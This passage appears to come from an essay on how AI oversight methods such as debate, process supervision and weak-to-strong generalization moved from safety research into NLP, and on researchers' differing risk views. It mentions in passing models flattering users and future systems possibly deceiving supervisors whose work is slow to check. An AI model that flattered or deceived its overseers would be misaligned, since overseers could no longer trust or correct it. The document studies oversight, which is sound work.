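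In the workshop talk, Bowman gave safety researchers the practical reason first. He wanted people to be able to ask a model for drug candidates against a new disease and trust the answer, since an unreliable answer would be useless. The safety reasons came second. The work would make it harder for AI systems to convince people of falsehoods, and it would let developers correct models that tell users what they want to hear. Usefulness was therefore part of Bowman's own case for the work, not just a way to win over NLP researchers.

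A listener asked why the models could not work more like authors and peer reviewers, with each side saying only what it believes. Bowman replied that people who want to argue for a claim usually believe it, but that nobody should assume this of a language model. A criminal trial is a closer comparison, because everyone's motives are somewhat suspect. This suspicion is the main difference from multi-agent debate, in which the models usually work as colleagues.

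The talk also set a narrower goal than the 2018 proposal. Irving and colleagues wanted debate to work when nobody could read the full argument, but Bowman's version fails if even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge. So some of the change in purpose happened within safety research, as people looked for a version they could test.

Bowman's group, with others at Anthropic, ran many of the experiments on whether debate helps a judge. The group's link to multi-agent debate is much weaker, because the founding papers in that area give their own reasons for using debate. Other safety researchers stressed practical benefits more than Bowman did. Lightman and colleagues recommended process supervision partly because it made models better at mathematics, and Burns and colleagues designed an experiment that almost any group could repeat.

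A test can also lose its original purpose without anyone intending it. Researchers at New York University built GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as a harder test for debate. Even experts in other fields find its questions difficult when given half an hour or more and a search engine. Developers now mainly use GPQA to show how capable their models are. QuALITY had changed in the opposite direction, from a reading benchmark to a test of oversight.

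### Separate communities

Researchers can keep an idea's original purpose only if they know it. In a study that Silva and Oduro draw on, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members share a commitment to preventing catastrophes and often have the same funders. The community developed mostly outside universities, around online forums, career advice, forecasting and prize contests.

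Such institutions can put outsiders off. In a comment, Bowman expected one safety prize contest to look "pretty fishy to established researchers". Its prizes were large, its criteria were subjective, and its judges came from a small circle.

Transformer describes mutual distrust between academics and AI safety researchers. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, says that until recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compares their reaction to people's suspicion of someone who wants to recruit them to a religion. NLP researchers have complained that newcomers to interpretability ignore academic conferences and rediscover existing methods. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish at machine learning conferences, they tended to say that they already worked with everyone they wanted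 to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, adds that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI.

A small survey suggests that many researchers had not come across this work. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts about their views and their knowledge of safety concepts. Among the academics, 63% had never heard of "scalable oversight" or knew only the name. Yet 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Those who knew least about safety concepts were the least concerned. Learning about the arguments may make people more concerned, or people who find the arguments unconvincing may read less about them. Only about 10% of those invited took part,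 and most respondents came from machine learning rather than NLP.

Lack of contact between oversight and NLP researchers could explain why the shopping recommendation paper by Yong and colleagues repeats a short description of the 2018 proposal but leaves out the human judge. It does not explain the paper by Du and colleagues, who knew about the judge and described that part of the proposal correctly. The two groups were also not completely separate, since ICML accepted both experimental and theoretical papers on oversight debate. Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship data do not show how far apart the groups were, because they compare safety researchers with ethics researchers.

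### What researchers worry about

The NLP Community Metasurvey is the most direct evidence of disagreement. Michael and colleagues analyzed answers from 327 people who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of those eligible. The table shows how many of those who took a side agreed with each of four statements.

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
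| AI could plausibly bring change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution this century | 73% |
| Understanding artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% |
| Recent large models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% |

In 2022, most respondents did not accept that such a catastrophe was plausible, but a large minority did. Some said that the comparison to nuclear war was too extreme and that they would have agreed with a milder statement. Others disliked the suggestion that AI systems make decisions, because people choose the data and decide how to use the systems. Women (46%) and members of underrepresented minorities (53%) were more likely to agree.

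The survey sample was not representative. Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of ACL members, while researchers from Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of respondents but 26% of members. Bowman, Alicia Parrish and Julian Michael, who all worked on debate as an oversight method, helped run the survey and advertised it partly through their own networks, which may have attracted people who shared their interests.

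Later surveys of AI researchers give a different impression because their questions were different. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers who had published AI papers, including some in NLP, in mid-2024. When asked what worried them most, only 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%) were more common answers. O'Donovan and colleagues present these results as a corrective to what they see as AI safety's focus on speculative, long-term risks.

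The 36% and the 3% are compatible, because a researcher can think a catastrophe plausible and still worry more about misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues also criticize a 2023 survey that asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability of human extinction or a similar disaster. They argue that such questions treat researchers as forecasters and hide their uncertainty. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines that followed, which reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

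Many NLP researchers may have no strong view on superhuman AI and care about other things. *Phil Resnik's ACL keynote*, from July 2026, summarizes a speech about how the commercial success of language models has affected the field. Resnik is concerned with the balance between older knowledge and new approaches, and between studying human language and using language to operate AI systems.

### The dispute over what counts as safety

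For some critics, dropping the original motive would be a deliberate choice. Silva and Oduro argue that the field's definition of safety determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose as mere bias. Only 11% of the safety papers in their study mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. AI companies' safety frameworks typically require action when a model could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, but most have no such threshold for racial discrimination. Silva and Oduro name NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks as exceptions.

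They also cite work that traces the safety movement's ideas to eugenics. That history matters when judging the movement, but it does not show whether people will be able to supervise more capable AI. The argument about priorities does not depend on that history. Biased systems already harm people, whereas the 2018 proposals concern systems that did not exist at the time. On this view, a researcher who uses debate to reduce false statements today has chosen the better-documented problem.

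The study by Ahmed and colleagues appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. According to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's editors go further, arguing that a small group of wealthy industrialists appears to limit what computer scientists can say in their publications. If so, when a paper doesn't mention a motive, that is weak evidence of what its authors believe, whichever side they are on.

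In *What Is AI Safety?*, Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini define AI safety more broadly, as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whether that harm is discrimination, loss of privacy or large-scale terrorism. They want people to judge each project on its merits, and they want researchers who work on different kinds of harm to collaborate more closely. Under this definition, using debate to protect people from false medical advice would be safety research, even without a weaker judge, but using it only to raise a mathematics score would not.

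Bowman answers the charge of speculation by arguing that even a small risk of a global catastrophe warrants a strong response, and that simple attempts to disprove the arguments for this risk have failed. The second point is less persuasive than it sounds, because critics could say that those attempts failed only because nobody can test the arguments. Bowman makes a stronger, practical argument that reliable methods would take years to develop, so waiting for clear evidence of danger could mean starting too late. Bowman also treats present-day bias as a serious problem in its own right and does not ask NLP researchers to neglect it.

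Part of the premise has become less speculative since 2021, because supervisors already face work that is slow to check, such as GPT-6 Astra's results in theoretical physics. It is still disputed whether future systems would exploit this to deceive people.

### The best explanation for each idea

The best explanation for how multi-agent debate began is that it arose separately from oversight research. Incentives then explain how it developed, since dropping the weaker judge tends to raise scores and benchmarks make small gains easy to report. The experiments on whether debate helps a judge appear to be deliberate adaptations of the oversight idea, but they mostly kept its original purpose.

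Amplification needs separate explanations for question splitting and process supervision. NLP researchers were already splitting questions to get better answers, so again the purpose may not have changed. Process supervision did come out of safety research, but its supporters promoted it partly as a way to improve performance. Human labels were expensive, so others then replaced people's judgments with automatic scores. Translation and incentives both contributed to that change.

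Deliberate translation best explains the change in weak-to-strong generalization. OpenAI's researchers wanted others to take up the problem and made the experiment easy to repeat, and many later papers still begin by discussing superhuman AI. Incentives explain why some of those papers then use weak supervisors to save money. Separate origin and lack of contact can't explain papers that borrow OpenAI's measure and repeat its reasons for studying the problem.

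Disagreement with the safety motive is the hardest explanation to assess. Critics have openly disagreed with it, and the surveys show that many researchers have other priorities. But Du and colleagues describe the 2018 proposal without criticizing it, and researchers who reject a motive rarely have reason to discuss it in a paper about improving accuracy.
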